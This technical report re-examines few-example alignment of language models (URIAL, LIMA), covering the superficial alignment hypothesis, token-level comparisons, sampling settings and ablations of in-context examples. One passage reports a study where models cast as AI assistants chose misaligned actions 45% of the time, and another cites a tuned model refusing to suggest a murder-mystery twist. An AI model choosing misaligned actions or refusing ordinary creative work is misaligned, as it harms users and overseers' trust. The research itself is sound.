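# Re-testing few-example alignment of language models on conversation, reasoning, safety and long-form factuality

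## What URIAL and LIMA claimed, and on what evidence

Few-example alignment means turning a pretrained language model into a usable assistant with between one and a few thousand examples. Commercial developers normally use far more, up to millions of examples and millions of interactions with human annotators. Two studies from 2023 argued that much of this effort may be unnecessary. LIMA is a model that researchers at Meta AI and three universities trained on 1,000 examples. URIAL is a prompt of about a thousand tokens from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) and the University of Washington. It contains three examples and gets assistant-like answers from a pretrained model without further training. Both teams reported that people or judge models (language models that grade other models' answers) sometimes rated the resulting answers as highly as those of systems trained with human feedback.

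### From base model to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine these probabilities. Developers produce a base model through pretraining, in which they adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text.

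A base model continues text, which is different from answering a question. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced URIAL, describes how a base model may repeat the question, invent further questions or add unrequested background. Sometimes the model does answer, but in a rambling or unhelpful way.

Developers usually fix this in two stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues the model's training on pairs of prompts and answers so that it learns to produce similar answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. People compare answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which ones people prefer, then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In this report, "tuned model" means the finished product, such as Llama-2-chat, the tuned version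 of Meta's base model Llama-2.

In in-context learning, the user puts a few worked examples, or demonstrations, into the prompt before the real question, and the model continues the pattern. When the demonstrations show an assistant answering questions politely and well, this is called in-context alignment. It does not change the model's weights, so its effect lasts only while the demonstrations stay in the prompt.

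### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed a reason why a thousand examples might align a model as well as a million, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text includes forum quarrels, advertisements, encyclopaedia entries and patient expert answers, and alignment, on this view, selects the last kind. Zhou and colleagues inferred that if alignment is largely about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

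If the hypothesis is true, a few examples should suffice, but success with a few examples doesn't prove the hypothesis. A few examples can also suffice on a particular test because it mostly rewards style, and such a result doesn't show where an assistant's other abilities come from. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on what the tests measured.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the hypothesis's terms "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" were never precisely defined. Supporters could therefore cite a small training set (as in LIMA), a small number of changed parameters, or a good prompt with no change to the weights (as in URIAL) as evidence for the same hypothesis. Critics took these terms to imply that performance should level off after very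 little training, and found many tasks where it did not.

Their repair is to measure how much information it takes to adapt a model. For a task *T*, a target score *δ* and a model with weights *θ*, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ },

the length in bits of the shortest program *P* that reaches the target when it has access to the model. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks which would need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it. A file of training examples counts towards the length of such a program, and so does a prompt, which puts LIMA and URIAL on one scale.

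Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimated these lengths for mathematics, translation and instruction following on three open models. Programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude. This is decent support for the idea that the ability is already there after pretraining, but it also suggests that post-training makes the ability much easier to reach. They decline to say how short a program must be, or how good the performance, before adaptation counts as superficial, so even the precise version of the claim leaves superficiality a matter of degree.

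The hypothesis is still cited in a looser form. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises it as the view that alignment mainly alters output style and leaves core capabilities unchanged.

### How LIMA was built and tested

To test their corollary, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts with answers. They wanted the prompts to vary widely, with every answer in the same helpful assistant's voice.

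| Source of training examples | Examples | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology forums | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other forums | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

The averages imply that wikiHow, with a fifth of the examples, supplies nearly half of the roughly 750,000 tokens of training text.

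The LIMA team took the highest-scoring questions from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums and kept the top answer only if it scored at least 10. They dropped answers that were under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, used the first person or mentioned other answers. For wikiHow, they used article titles as prompts and the article text as answers. Popular Reddit posts are often jokes, so the team chose the Reddit stories by hand. They wrote 200 answers themselves in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. The training set also includes 13 toxic or malicious prompts, paired with full or partial refusals.

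LIMA was trained without a reward model or preference data in the usual sense, but human preference still shaped the choice of examples through forum users' votes and the researchers' taste. The count of 1,000 training examples is therefore a poor measure of how much human judgment went into choosing them. Zhou and colleagues list the mental effort of constructing such examples, which is hard to scale up, as the main limitation of the approach.

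LIMA used fairly ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model for 15 passes over the data, in batches of 32 examples, while the learning rate fell from 0.00001 to 0.000001. It trimmed texts to 2,048 tokens and added a special token to mark the end of each speaker's turn. The one notable departure from standard practice was heavier use of dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training to limit memorisation. The dropout rate rose from zero in the bottom layer to 0.3 in the top one.

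LIMA chose its final model by hand, which matters to anyone repeating the experiment. The usual guide is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text held back from training, but here perplexity got worse while the answers got better. The team therefore used 50 development prompts to pick a version from between the fifth and tenth passes through the training data.

The LIMA paper tested its model on 300 single-turn prompts. Seventy came from Reddit's r/AskReddit, and a second group of the researchers wrote the other 230. Crowd workers saw a prompt with two answers and chose the better one, or marked neither as significantly better. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Anthropic's Claude's in 46%, Google's Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

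These percentages count ties in LIMA's favour. Annotators preferred GPT-4 outright in 57% of cases and Claude in 54%. The trends were similar when GPT-4 was the judge, and it preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19% of the time. All the rival answers date from April 2023. This is a striking result for a model with 1,000 training examples, though LIMA was still some way short of the best systems of the time.

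The comparison is harder to interpret as evidence about RLHF. GPT-4, Claude, Bard and DaVinci003 were all built on different base models from LIMA's, so each result mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of pretraining. The only other model that shared LIMA's base was a version of LLaMA 65B that the team trained on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. LIMA's answers tended to be rated above that model's, which is good evidence that 1,000 careful examples can do better than 52,000 cheaper ones. This result is not evidence about preference training, because the Alpaca model had none, and the paper did not compare LIMA with an RLHF version of LLaMA 65B.

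Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers without comparing them to another model's. Half were excellent, and 44 of the 50 met the requirements of the prompt. Forty-three of the 50 prompts had a training example that was somewhat related in format, so the team added more unfamiliar prompts, bringing the number of unfamiliar ones to 20. LIMA failed 20% of these and gave excellent answers to 45%, which suggests that it generalises, though the sample is small. The test may have been slightly too easy, because the two groups who wrote the training and test prompts had significant contact beforehand. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some shared assumptions show up in the data.

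### What tuning changes, token by token

Good answers after light training are indirect evidence that tuning changes little. Lin and colleagues examined the change directly by comparing each tuned model with its base model, one token at a time.

In the URIAL paper, Lin et al. gave a question *q* to a tuned model and recorded its answer, o₁, o₂ and so on, taking the most probable token at each step. At each position *t*, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and found the rank of the tuned model's next token, o_t, among the base model's predictions. A position is unshifted if o_t ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

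Across 1,000 prompts, with Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal. Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models gave similar results. The words at shifted positions were mostly stylistic, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Factual words were mostly unshifted. In an answer about the smallest dog breed, for example, "Chihuahua" was already the base model's first choice. The two models also differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

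In one example of a marginal position, the chat model is asked who created Superman and describes Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster as "two American comic book artists and writers". After "comic book", the chat model gives "artists" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%, while the base model ranks "writers" first at 58% and "artists" third at 13%. This difference does not change the substance of the answer.

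Lin and colleagues took these results as direct and substantial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. The results do support the part about knowledge, at least for questions of this kind. They are weaker evidence that tuning is dispensable, because at every position the base model predicts the next token from what the tuned model has written so far, never from its own text. If 22.3% of the tuned model's tokens differ from the base model's first choice, then a base model that always took its own first choice would diverge from the tuned model's answer within about five tokens on average, and the comparison cannot show what it would write after that.

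A token count also weights all tokens equally. The single token "cannot" can decide whether a user gets any help, and a wrong step in a calculation may also be only one token. Either would barely change an average over a thousand mostly open-ended prompts.

### The URIAL prompt

URIAL, short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment", is based on the idea that if tuning mostly affects a response's style and opening words, a prompt might supply them instead. The default prompt has 1,011 tokens and is the same for every question.

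The URIAL prompt opens with a short set of rules, which Lin and colleagues adapted from the instructions for Llama-2-chat. The rules describe the rest of the prompt as a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, with questions under one heading and answers under another. Answers should be helpful, honest, well structured, detailed and engaging. The rules forbid fake, harmful or illegal content, and the assistant may decline to discuss some controversial topics.

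Three questions follow, each with a carefully written answer. The first asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money; the answer expresses sympathy, declines to help, and suggests talking to someone or going to the authorities. The second asks how a detective can get a suspect to confess without violating the suspect's rights, and the third asks for common types of renewable energy. The general format is to acknowledge the question, give a numbered list with a topic and details for each item, and finish with a short summary in a friendly tone. Only the detective and energy answers contain a list, since the first answer is a refusal.

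The user's question goes at the end, under the same heading as the three example questions, and the base model writes what comes next. The headings and quotation marks around each entry help the model start and stop in the right places. Because the first thousand tokens are always the same, a computer can process them once and store the result, which reduces the compute needed for each question.

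Comparing URIAL with simpler prompts helps show how much of its benefit comes from the restyling. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024) make this comparison on Llama-2-7B in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, the conference version of the paper, using scores from 1 to 5. The base model averaged 2.90 with a bare template and no examples, and 3.18 with three plain examples. Retrieving the three most similar examples for each question from a pool of about 800,000 gave 3.72. URIAL, with three fixed, restyled examples, averaged 4.33.

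Surprisingly, well-written examples did better than relevant ones. The comparison does not quite isolate the effect of style, because URIAL adds written rules as well as restyled answers, and the plain-example prompt had neither. About a third of URIAL's gain over plain examples comes from the safety score, where the rules and the example refusal probably account for much of the improvement.

### URIAL's own test

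The main test used 1,000 prompts from existing collections. Lin and colleagues took 420 from AlpacaEval (general instructions), 300 from LIMA and 80 from MT-Bench (conversations). GPT-4 rated the answers to these 800 from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The other 200 prompts were harmful requests, and ChatGPT rated those answers for safety. The main score is the unweighted average of the six ratings.

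Unlike LIMA's test, this one set each base model against a tuned version of the same model.

| Base model | With URIAL | Developer's tuned version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) | +0.19 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) | +0.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) | −0.14 |

URIAL scored higher on two of the three models. On Llama-2-70B (both versions ran in a compressed form), it nearly matched GPT-3.5's score of 4.75. It lost on Llama-2-7B, almost entirely because of its lower safety score. Lin and colleagues concluded that SFT and RLHF may matter less for a well-pretrained base model than people had believed, "at least in the scenarios covered by our evaluation".

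Lin and colleagues explain these results by saying that URIAL needs a strong base model. This may well be right, but they tested only three models, and the scores also fit another explanation. Mistral-7B is a better base model than Llama-2-7B, but its official tuned version scored slightly lower than Llama-2-7B's. URIAL's clearest win was therefore over a model that had no preference training and whose tuning had perhaps not made full use of its base model. Against models tuned with RLHF, URIAL won once, narrowly, and lost once. Lin and colleagues call the win on Llama-2-70B significant, but they report no confidence interval for the gap of 0.07 on a five-point scale.

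Annotators who directly compared answers to a sample of 100 prompts mostly saw no difference. They preferred Mistral-7B with URIAL in 20.0% of cases and the tuned version in 8.9%, and called the remaining 71.1% ties. For Llama-2-70B, the split was 16.5% to 8.4%, with 75.1% ties. These results slightly favour URIAL, but they are much stronger evidence that it is about as good as tuning than that it is better.

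AI2 later published head-to-head results on AlpacaEval with the code. These are even closer for Mistral-7B, with URIAL winning 31.9% of comparisons on helpfulness and losing 29.2%. On Llama-2-7B, the model where URIAL trails on the overall average, it won 42.1% on helpfulness and lost 37.0%.

Lin and colleagues also argued that tuning can damage a model. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the tuned Mistral-7B answered no, while the base model with URIAL correctly answered that it had become Meta. The tuned Llama-2-70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery because murder mysteries may cause harm. Single cases like these are easy to find on either side. The paper also cites stronger evidence from earlier measurements, in which SFT on one machine-generated dataset cut the score of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from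 42.5 to 30.3. This shows that SFT on poor data can hurt a model, but not that careful tuning necessarily does.

### Where the evidence was thin

Both studies tested their models almost entirely on the first turn of a conversation. Zhou and colleagues tried LIMA in only ten live conversations, and it often lost track of them until they added 30 dialogues to its training data. Lin and colleagues answered "Yes!" to whether URIAL could handle several turns, based on a single chat about a Bloody Mary. When AI2 later published two-turn MT-Bench scores, every base model using URIAL scored lower on the second turn than on the first.

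The evaluation did little to measure correctness on questions with right or wrong answers. The 1,000 prompts include some mathematics and coding, but GPT-4 rated those answers on the same five scales as the rest, and the published scores include no separate count of correct solutions. The breakdown by category still showed URIAL and the other open models falling behind OpenAI's on coding, mathematics and scientific topics. Lin and colleagues advise against replacing SFT or RLHF with URIAL in all scenarios. They write that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), a caveat that people tend to leave out when they cite the paper as proof that tuning is superficial.

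The papers also report no attacks designed against their own methods. LIMA was tested on 30 sensitive prompts and URIAL on 200 harmful ones, all fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can rephrase and try again. Zhou and colleagues concede that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample can often lead LIMA to a weak response.

Neither URIAL nor LIMA checked long answers claim by claim. URIAL's factuality scores, 4.50 out of 5 on Mistral-7B against 4.29 for the tuned version, are GPT-4's impressions of whole answers. The grading prompt contained the question, the answer and a scoring guide, but no reference material for checking facts. The scores therefore don't measure how many of an answer's claims are false or how much important information it left out.

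## Choosing the models to compare and the sampling settings

Before writing any test questions, anyone who re-runs the URIAL or LIMA comparison needs to choose a tuned model to compare against, a base model to build on, and the sampling settings that control how the software picks each token of an answer. Any of these choices can create or hide a gap between the methods.

### The opponent

URIAL's clearest win was over Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1, which had SFT but no preference training. Developers usually add preference training, using either RLHF or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. This win is therefore weak evidence about how URIAL compares with models that had both SFT and preference training.

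*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) re-tested URIAL on MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers from 1 to 10 in 80 two-turn conversations. URIAL came within 0.18 points of Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 but fell 1.37 points short of v0.2. About two-thirds of the increase in the gap came from v0.2 Instruct scoring higher than v0.1, and the rest from URIAL scoring lower on the newer base model.

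The open model family Olmo 3 gives a clearer view of what each stage of training adds, because *Olmo 3* (2025) reports scores after every stage. These are the figures for the 32-billion-parameter assistant, whose last stage is reinforcement learning (RL):

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-adjusted win rate, %) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
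| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

A few-example method that scored 50 on AlpacaEval 2 with this base model would beat the SFT version by about 8 points and trail the DPO version by about 20. On safety, however, the SFT version is the hardest to beat, and on precise instructions the choice of version barely matters. The final model isn't always the strongest comparison either, since the RL stage raised the mathematics score by 7 points but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.

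In Lin and colleagues' results, whether URIAL outperforms a tuned model depends on which model it is compared with. On Llama-2-7B, URIAL scored 4.22 out of 5 for helpfulness. That was higher than Llama-2-chat, which had RLHF and scored 4.10, but lower than Vicuna, which was trained from the same base model with SFT only and scored 4.43. Llama-2-chat did better than Vicuna on safety, however, with 5.00 against 4.60. It therefore makes sense to report results against both kinds of model, separately for each ability.

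A developer's tuned model is the right comparison for testing whether a few examples can replace the standard pipeline. This comparison can't show why one model did better, because the developer used more examples, different examples and often preference data as well. Testing whether a prompt works as well as training requires fine-tuning the same base model on the examples used in the prompt, as Zhao and colleagues also did. For LIMA, the natural comparison is with the same base model after preference training, which the original study left out.

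The tuned model should also run with its normal prompt rather than the URIAL prompt, which lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2's first-turn score from 7.92 to 7.58. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by using the system prompts that each tuned model's developers recommend.

### What a base model has already seen

The original argument for few-example alignment assumes that the base model has learned only from ordinary text. Lin and colleagues state that their three base models had not been tuned on instruction data, but this doesn't rule out instruction data in the pretraining text. For many recent base models, the developers' documentation shows that the pretraining text contained a lot of it.

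This data often enters during midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of text. Olmo 3's main midtraining mix has about 100 billion tokens. It includes 1.45 million documents (1.1 billion tokens) from the SFT data for Tülu 3, an earlier assistant, and 5 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of language tasks written as instructions. About 8.3 billion more tokens are thinking traces, which record other models' step-by-step reasoning through problems. The developers added this material to prepare the model for later tuning, and they still call the result a base model. The Tülu portion alone has more than a thousand times as many tokens as LIMA's training set.

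The Olmo team also measured the effect of the added data by running midtraining twice with the same number of tokens, once with the instruction data and thinking traces and once without. Including the data raised the average score on the team's tests for base models from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of instructions from that of thinking traces, and it doesn't measure how well either model chats. Running URIAL on such a pair of models would be a very good test of how much its success depends on instruction data.

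Other developers do much the same. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes three midtraining runs on the Olmo 3 mix that differ only in some science and reasoning material, so all three included the instruction data. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes pretraining text that includes trillions of tokens written by earlier Qwen models, in formats such as textbooks, question-answering and instructions, but doesn't give the share of each format. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes midtraining a later coding model on question-answer pairs and multi-turn coding sessions, with a tuned Qwen model as the teacher.

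Such data seems to change how a base model behaves. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that all the Qwen2.5 base models it tested acted as chat models without any template. In *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), Qwen2.5 base models followed instructions such as putting the final answer in a box, while Llama 3 base models gave inconsistent answers, and the paper's reinforcement learning method failed on the Llama models. Both papers suggest that question-answer pairs in Qwen's pretraining data are the cause. This is plausible but unproven, because Qwen and Llama models differ in many other ways.

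If URIAL works on a base model like these, the result shows that three examples can bring out assistant behaviour, but that behaviour may already have been trained in, so the result does not show what raw pretraining gives. The program-length measure of Vergara-Browne and colleagues has the same limitation, since it counts only the information added to the finished base model. A million instruction examples used to train the base model would not count, and they could make the remaining adaptation look very small.

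A cleaner test needs a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) from before any instruction data was added. Arcee AI claims in its *Trinity Large* announcement that most "base" releases have some instruction data "baked in", but gives no count. The company released a 400-billion-parameter checkpoint called TrueBase, trained on 10 trillion tokens with no instruction data, and the finished base model from the same run, trained on 17 trillion. Testing URIAL on both would be informative, but a better score on the finished model could also come from the extra 7 trillion tokens or from the gradual lowering of the learning rate, which TrueBase had not undergone.

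Even without instruction data, the text a base model is trained on can affect how safely it behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The baseline model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, the rate fell to 9%. Adding such documents only in the last tenth of training produced most of this reduction. URIAL's prompt also tells the model that it is an AI assistant, so the same rules and examples could produce safer answers on one base model than on another because of differences in their pretraining text.

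Testers have even less choice with the leading closed models, because their developers rarely let outsiders use the base versions. Zhao and colleagues could test base GPT-4 only because OpenAI gave them access through a programme for researchers. Most of the evidence on few-example alignment therefore comes from open models, often small ones.

### How the software picks each token

The probability of each candidate token *i* depends on a raw score from the model, *z*ᵢ, and on a setting called temperature, *τ*:

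pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ).

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, so a top-p of 1 removes nothing. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. With a penalty of 1.15, the usual method divides positive scores by 1.15 and multiplies negative scores by 1.15. A penalty of 1 has no effect.

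Sampling settings matter most for base models. Pretraining text is so varied that a base model gives many odd continuations a little probability. At temperature 1, the software will sometimes pick one, and the model then has to continue from it. At temperature 0, a base model can get stuck repeating itself, which a repetition penalty helps prevent.

URIAL's MT-Bench runs used temperature 0, top-p 1 and a repetition penalty of 1.15. By default, MT-Bench varies the temperature by question type and applies no repetition penalty. URIAL's settings also vary between tests, since AI2's example command for AlpacaEval uses a temperature of 0.3 and a repetition penalty of 1.1.

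Zhao and colleagues tested how much this matters on Mistral-7B-v0.2, comparing the bare base model, the base model with URIAL and the tuned version. They kept the penalty at 1.15, varied temperature and top-p, and recorded the first-turn MT-Bench score for each combination. The tuned model scored about the same throughout. The base model with URIAL also had fairly stable scores, except at temperature 1 with top-p 1. The bare base model's scores varied much more, mostly with temperature. Further runs without the penalty, and on Llama-3.1-8B, led to the same conclusion.

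At URIAL's own settings, the bare base model scored 6.61 with no examples, and URIAL scored 7.00. Much of the performance that seemed to come from URIAL's three well-written examples was therefore present without them.

### How much credit the examples earn

This is why a re-test needs the bare base model as a control, with the same sampling settings as URIAL. A reader who sees only URIAL's 7.00 and the tuned model's 8.06 will probably conclude that a prompt does most of the work of tuning. With the control, it is possible to calculate how much of the distance from the base model to the tuned model the prompt actually covers:

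share of gap closed = (URIAL − bare base) / (tuned − bare base).

On this test, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 bare, 7.00 with URIAL and 8.06 after tuning, so the prompt closed (7.00 − 6.61) / (8.06 − 6.61), or 27%, of the gap between the bare and tuned models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25, 6.95 and 8.27, so the prompt closed 35% of the gap.

These percentages are rough. In other runs in the same paper, the bare Mistral model scored 6.52 and the tuned one 7.92, and the share for Mistral ranges from 26% to 34% depending on which runs you combine. There are also only 80 questions, so a difference of 0.39 is 31 points in total, and four or five answers that improved from a 1 to an 8 would account for all of it.

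The examples raise scores far more on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. URIAL raised the bare Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate from 2.9% to 8.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 3.0% to 7.3%. One possible reason is that a plain but adequate answer can score decently on its own but still lose nearly every direct comparison with a polished one.

In their own test, Lin and colleagues reported results for bare base models for Llama but not for Mistral-7B. With a simple template and no examples, Llama-2-70B averaged 3.33 out of 5, against 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 for the tuned version, so by this measure URIAL closed the whole gap between the base and tuned models. About two-fifths of URIAL's gain came from the safety score, which rose from 1.50 to 4.96.

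Sampling settings also affect how much the examples appear to help. At higher temperatures, the bare model does worse while URIAL mostly holds up, so the gap between them widens. This partly reflects a real benefit, because both examples and tuning help keep answers good when sampling is more random. Testing only at temperature 0 hides that benefit, but using only temperature 1 exaggerates the gap for anyone who is free to choose the temperature.

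There is a case for giving each model the settings that suit it. In their main comparisons, Zhao and colleagues used temperature 0 for every model but applied the repetition penalty only to the base models. This seems reasonable, since the tuned model was so stable. But choosing the best settings on the test questions would give an unfair advantage to whichever model is most sensitive to the settings. It is safer to choose settings on separate development questions and also report results with the same settings for every model.

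### Templates, stopping rules and compression

A chat template is the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A tuned model is meant to be used with the template it was trained on, but some base models are also sensitive to the choice of template. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 7.9 over five mathematics tests with one template and 24.2 with another.

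The Olmo team saw a more extreme case when they put special chat markers into midtraining data. The model began to write those markers in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. It scored 46.02 when the team used ordinary text instead of the markers. They attribute the collapse mainly to scoring software that could no longer find the answers. A zero like this is easy to mistake for a failure of reasoning, so it is worth reading some raw answers before trusting any score.

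Base models also need a stopping rule, such as cutting the answer at URIAL's next heading. Otherwise the judge will grade any further questions that the model invents. A length limit is also necessary, but a low one would hurt some models more than others. In URIAL's test, the tuned Llama-2-70B wrote 258 words on average, compared with 171 for the base model with URIAL.

Testers often compress large models through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Lin and colleagues used 4-bit versions of both Llama-2-70B models, and Zhao and colleagues did the same with both versions of the larger Mixtral-8x22B. A fair test requires at least the same compression for both models, although compression may still harm one more than the other.

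A re-test should fix the following before it starts, and report them with the scores:

- the exact version of each tuned opponent, and whether it had SFT only or preference training as well
- the exact base checkpoint, and what its developer has disclosed about instruction data in pretraining
- temperature, top-p and repetition penalty for every model, and how the testers chose them
- the bare base model's score at the same settings as the few-example method
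- the full template and system prompt for each model
- the stopping rule and the maximum answer length
- the number of bits per weight

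## Choosing the examples, and whether more of them help

URIAL's three examples are one choice among very many, so a low score with them doesn't show that in-context alignment has failed. A fair re-test should use good examples, try different numbers of them, and choose between them without looking at the test questions. Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from Zhao and colleagues, who focused on first-turn scores on MT-Bench. (Extra single-turn examples tend to lower the second-turn score.)

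### What each part of the prompt adds

Zhao and colleagues ran Mistral-7B-v0.2 with every subset of URIAL's three examples, with and without the written rules. The score rose with the number of examples, while the rules made no clear difference.

The prompt they print, however, differs from the one in the original URIAL paper. The printed prompt's examples cover renewable energy, a school arithmetic problem and deep-frying a turkey, and its rules ask for thorough, well-structured answers but don't mention harm. General advice about good answers seems to add little once the examples demonstrate it, but the original rules, which forbid harmful content, could still matter on a safety test.

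Lin and colleagues had also varied the number of examples on their own five-point test. On Llama-2-70B, one example scored 4.62 and three scored 4.74. On Llama-2-7B, using eight examples instead of three raised the overall average from 4.33 to 4.37, but only because the safety score went up. The average of the other five ratings fell from 4.34 to 4.25. A different set of three examples scored 4.64 on Mistral-7B, compared with 4.63 for the original set. Lin and colleagues concluded that URIAL is robust to the choice of examples and recommended three as a good balance of performance and cost. Later tests suggest that the choice matters more than they concluded and three is often too few.

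### Pairing questions with the wrong answers

An example can show what a good answer looks like and how an answer should relate to its question. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones did little harm on classification and multiple-choice tasks, which suggests that the relation between question and answer is not always important. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on open-ended instructions, first with URIAL's three examples and then with those three plus three more found by searching for high-scoring examples.

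| What the prompt contains | Mistral-7B-v0.2, 3 examples | Llama-3.1-8B, 3 examples | Mistral-7B-v0.2, 6 examples | Llama-3.1-8B, 6 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Answers shuffled among the questions | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
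| Random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
| Correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

With three examples, the answers alone gave nearly the whole benefit, while the questions alone made performance worse. The tuned Mistral model's score fell from 7.92 to 4.29 with questions alone. Zhao and colleagues read its responses and found that it sometimes tried to answer every question in the prompt, which may help explain the drop.

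Shuffled answers were worse than no examples. Each answer is still correct and well written, but it follows the wrong question, so the model is given a pattern of ignoring what the user asked. With six shuffled examples, Llama-3.1-8B fell to 2.13 on a scale that starts at 1. Mistral scored 5.59 with its own six shuffled examples, so the damage varies a lot between models and sets of examples.

Random answers from the same category have roughly the right style but the wrong content. Three examples with these answers did about as well as no examples on Llama and slightly worse on Mistral. Answers from other categories, which usually have the wrong style too, did much worse. Zhao and colleagues conclude that correct content matters and correct style matters even more.

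I would be too quick to infer from this that the examples teach content.

The answers-only prompt did almost as well as the full one, so the three examples seem to help mostly through their style. Wrong content may hurt mainly because it breaks the link between question and answer. These results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, although a judge that grades overall impressions would reward style whether or not the hypothesis is true.

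With six examples, the questions seem to matter more, since the full prompt beat the answers alone by 0.41 on Mistral and 0.83 on Llama. Part of that gap probably arises because the search picked the extra examples for raising MT-Bench scores as matched question-answer pairs, so almost any change to them would likely lower the score.

### Adding more examples

To test larger numbers of examples, Zhao and colleagues drew them at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the pairs by combining randomly chosen skills, such as developing training programmes and digital proficiency. About 50 examples fit into Mistral-7B-v0.2's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and more than 200 fit into Llama-3.1-8B's. The team repeated the experiment with five random draws.

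First-turn scores rose until the prompt had between 10 and 30 examples, then levelled off. On Llama, they fell slightly when the prompt had more than 100. Adding URIAL's own examples did not significantly change this pattern.

AlpacaEval 2.0, with 805 prompts, gives a less noisy picture. These are length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo:

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
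|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| URIAL's three | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| 1 random SkillMix example | 12.0 | 8.7 |
| 3 random SkillMix examples | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| 10 random SkillMix examples | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| 20 random SkillMix examples | 13.2 | 15.2 |
| 50 random SkillMix examples | 13.8 | 15.5 |

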